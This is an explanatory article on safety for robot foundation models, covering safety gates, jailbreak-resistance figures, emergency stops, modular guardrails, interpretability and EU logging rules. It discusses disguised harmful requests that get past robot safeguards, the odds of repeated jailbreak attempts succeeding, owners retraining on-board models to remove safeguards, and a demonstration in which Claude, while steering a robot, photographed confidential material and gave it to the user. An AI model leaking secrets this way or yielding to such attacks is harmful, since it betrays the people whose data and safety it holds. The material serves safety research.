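*LEASH* (2026) uses three checks: a task gate, an action gate and a commit gate. Each returns a safety score, which software compares with a threshold. The test objects include a silicone knife, as well as a bowl of fake water and an unplugged power strip for simulating an electrical hazard without risking a shock.

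*LEASH* gives accidents and near misses the same label, so an arm about to hit a person and an arm that strikes the tabletop both count as harm. It uses a single label because judging how close each run came to damage would make the labels inconsistent. But a guardrail could halve the number of runs labeled harmful by preventing bumps against the table, without preventing any injuries. Sinha and colleagues ask for measures that separate harms by severity, which would show whether a guardrail prevents the serious ones.

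People can also disguise a harmful request as a routine one. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November, it published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark for this problem. According to EconoTimes, the company gave a jailbreak resistance of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. EconoTimes does not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. Argon served as a simulation engine in the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5, so its score does not measure the resistance of the VLA that moves the robot's hands.

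An attacker who keeps trying could still succeed against 99.5% resistance. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts worked would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 82% resistance, four attempts would make success more likely than not. Resistance to disguised instructions is also weak evidence that the robot will notice a hot pan when its instruction is harmless.

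### Stopping without a fall or a drop

Cutting the power is a good way to stop many factory arms, because brakes lock the joints and the base is bolted to the floor. But a humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly make small corrections. Without power it falls, possibly onto the person who cut the power. A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops its load, which reaches the floor from 90 centimetres up in about 0.4 seconds. Locked joints can also be dangerous if the arm has trapped someone's hand.

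Machine-safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has come to rest. A humanoid carrying a bowl would usually need something like category 1, in which it puts the bowl down, crouches or sits, and then switches off. If the fault is in the policy, a simpler controller has to run this sequence, using sensors that still work.

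Standards for such robots are still developing. The governance proposal *ARC: Autonomous Robotics Compliance* (unrelated to the ARC training recipe) lists a draft international standard for "dynamically stable mobile robots", ISO/CD 25785-1, alongside established standards for industrial and personal-care robots.

Google DeepMind (2026) says that Gemini Robotics ER 2 detects nearby people and brings the robot to a safe stop, and that the robot resumes only when the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. A factory therefore could not use it in place of a certified sensor.

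A person who watches the robot and holds a stop button has very little time. The distance the arm covers before it comes to rest is

distance = v × T + v² / (2b)

where v is its speed, T the delay before braking starts and b the braking rate. At half a metre per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, a person who takes one second to notice and press the button stops the arm after 52.5 centimetres. An automatic system that responds in a tenth of a second stops it after 7.5. In that one second, a policy that takes 127 milliseconds per call, like TacitVLA on some tasks, could compute seven new chunks.

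Lower speeds help, and so do movements that people can interpret early. Sinha and colleagues recall that research on human–robot interaction calls a movement *predictable* if it matches what an observer expects from a robot with a known goal, and *legible* if it lets an observer infer the goal as early as possible. If the bowl and a cup stand close together, a straight path towards the bowl is predictable but may look the same as a path to the cup for most of the way. A legible path would swing out to the bowl's side at the start. It would take slightly longer, but a person could object before the gripper arrived. Researchers do not yet know whether robot foundation models can learn to move this way without losing performance.

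### The case for separate guardrails

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety mechanisms must be separate from the model that controls the robot, and that there should be several, each for a different kind of failure.

They argue that safety training improves a model's usual behaviour, but if the model makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops the robot from acting on it. Adding one outside mechanism is not enough either, because a physical filter can't infer that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a language model that could infer this is too slow to prevent a collision. Systems that learn people's preferences adapt to them but put no hard limit on what the robot does.

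Kim and colleagues therefore propose a monitoring layer, which estimates risk from the robot's perception, plans and commands, and an intervention layer with two gates. The decision gate rejects inappropriate plans and makes the robot plan again. The action gate enforces physical limits on the robot's movement. Engineers should be able to test and update each part independently, and the robot's model should not be able to bypass them.

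The case is strongest for the action gate, because a physical filter's calculation holds whatever the policy computes. The case for the decision gate is weaker, because the gate needs a plan to examine and a VLA that writes no text gives it only an action chunk. The gate could examine the instruction instead, but the instruction may not determine what the robot does. Jiang and colleagues' robots mostly still fetched the original object after the instruction was changed to name a different one. A gate could approve "hand over the cup" and the arm could then hand over the medicine bottle.

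A gate that judges meaning also has to understand a great deal, so it will probably be another foundation model whose reasons cannot be read. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as judges can hallucinate and that attackers can manipulate them. Sinha and colleagues, who also favour guardrails, add that layers with mismatched timing or representations can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone.

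Adding layers of safeguards helps less when the layers miss the same hazards. Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three layers each miss one hazard in ten, independently, all three miss only one in 1,000. But if they all rely on the same camera, a smear on the lens could make them miss the same hazards, and together they could miss as many as one in ten. Kim and colleagues suggest aligning the layers' internal representations to make the safeguards faster and less cautious, but shared representations could give the layers a common weakness.

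### The case for studying the robot's own network

The Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), a nonprofit founded by researchers who steered OpenVLA with vectors matched to words, wants more work on interpreting, aligning and controlling robot foundation models. PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) focuses on robots that perform very well in tests and then cause unexpected harm. It sets aside the frequent failures of current robots, because developers must fix those before they can sell to households. Behavioral tests are least informative about a robot that performs well in them, which strengthens the case for examining its internal computation.

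PAISI also doubts that safeguards made for chatbots will work for robots. It cites a demonstration by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave the user the picture, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. The demonstration shows that a refusal learned in conversation can fail when the harmful act is physical, but it does not establish how often this happens.

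The structure of robot models is another reason for doubt. PAISI expects that many interpretability methods for language models may not work on action experts that use denoising. The reversed steering effects in π0.5's action expert support this concern. Robots also tend to run their models on board to avoid delays and lost connections. A chatbot company can monitor and block requests on its own servers, but someone who has the robot may be able to retrain its model to remove the safeguards.

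By late November, language models held the top two places in Playground's index of robot policies. This makes PAISI out of date where it says that developers do not use language models to control robots directly because they perform poorly. A robot controlled by a language model may write reasoning that a person can monitor. The model's safety training could still fail to carry over, since Claude, also a language model, was steering the robot in the demonstration.

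PAISI argues that the safety of robot models is neglected because the companies building them have raised over $18.7 billion, while dedicated safety funding, by its estimate, "rounds to zero". This comparison leaves out safety work inside companies such as Google DeepMind, and PAISI itself is asking for donations. Research in this area is still small compared with the investment in robots, but the number of interpretability studies on robot models grew quickly in 2026.

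Interpretability could also fill the gap in Kim and colleagues' decision gate. If a probe could reliably predict which object the arm was about to pick up, the gate could check for "medicine bottle" even when the word in the instruction was "cup".

### Records, explanations and the law

After an accident, engineers can explain part of what happened without interpreting the network. *Physical AI* points out that tracing the chain of causes can distinguish an unsafe plan from a safe plan carried out too late. Suppose the arm hits the glass, and the log shows that the policy was using a picture 0.8 seconds old. If someone moved the glass during that time, the old picture is the likely cause. If the picture was current and the chunk led straight through the glass, the engineers have to look inside the policy.

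They can do that later only if the robot saved the right data. The movement depends partly on randomly drawn noise, so the log needs that noise as well as the camera images, joint positions, instruction and software version. It should also contain each proposed chunk and any change a filter made to it. Storing the action expert's activations would take much more space. For π0.5, 920,000 activations at two bytes each, over ten rounds of denoising, come to about 18 megabytes per call. Engineers can instead recompute the activations from the inputs and the noise. They can then change one possible cause at a time and check whether the movement changes.

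The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, override the system and stop it in a safe state. These systems must also log events automatically. Under the original text, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as machines would apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so that date may no longer hold.

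The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires that machines with self-evolving control systems stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct them at all times. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep it for a year. A log of a filter's interventions could meet much of that requirement, because engineers can state exactly why a filter changed a movement. A filter or a physical barrier can also keep a robot within its movement space. Keeping it within its task is harder, since a robot can pick up the wrong object without leaving its permitted space.
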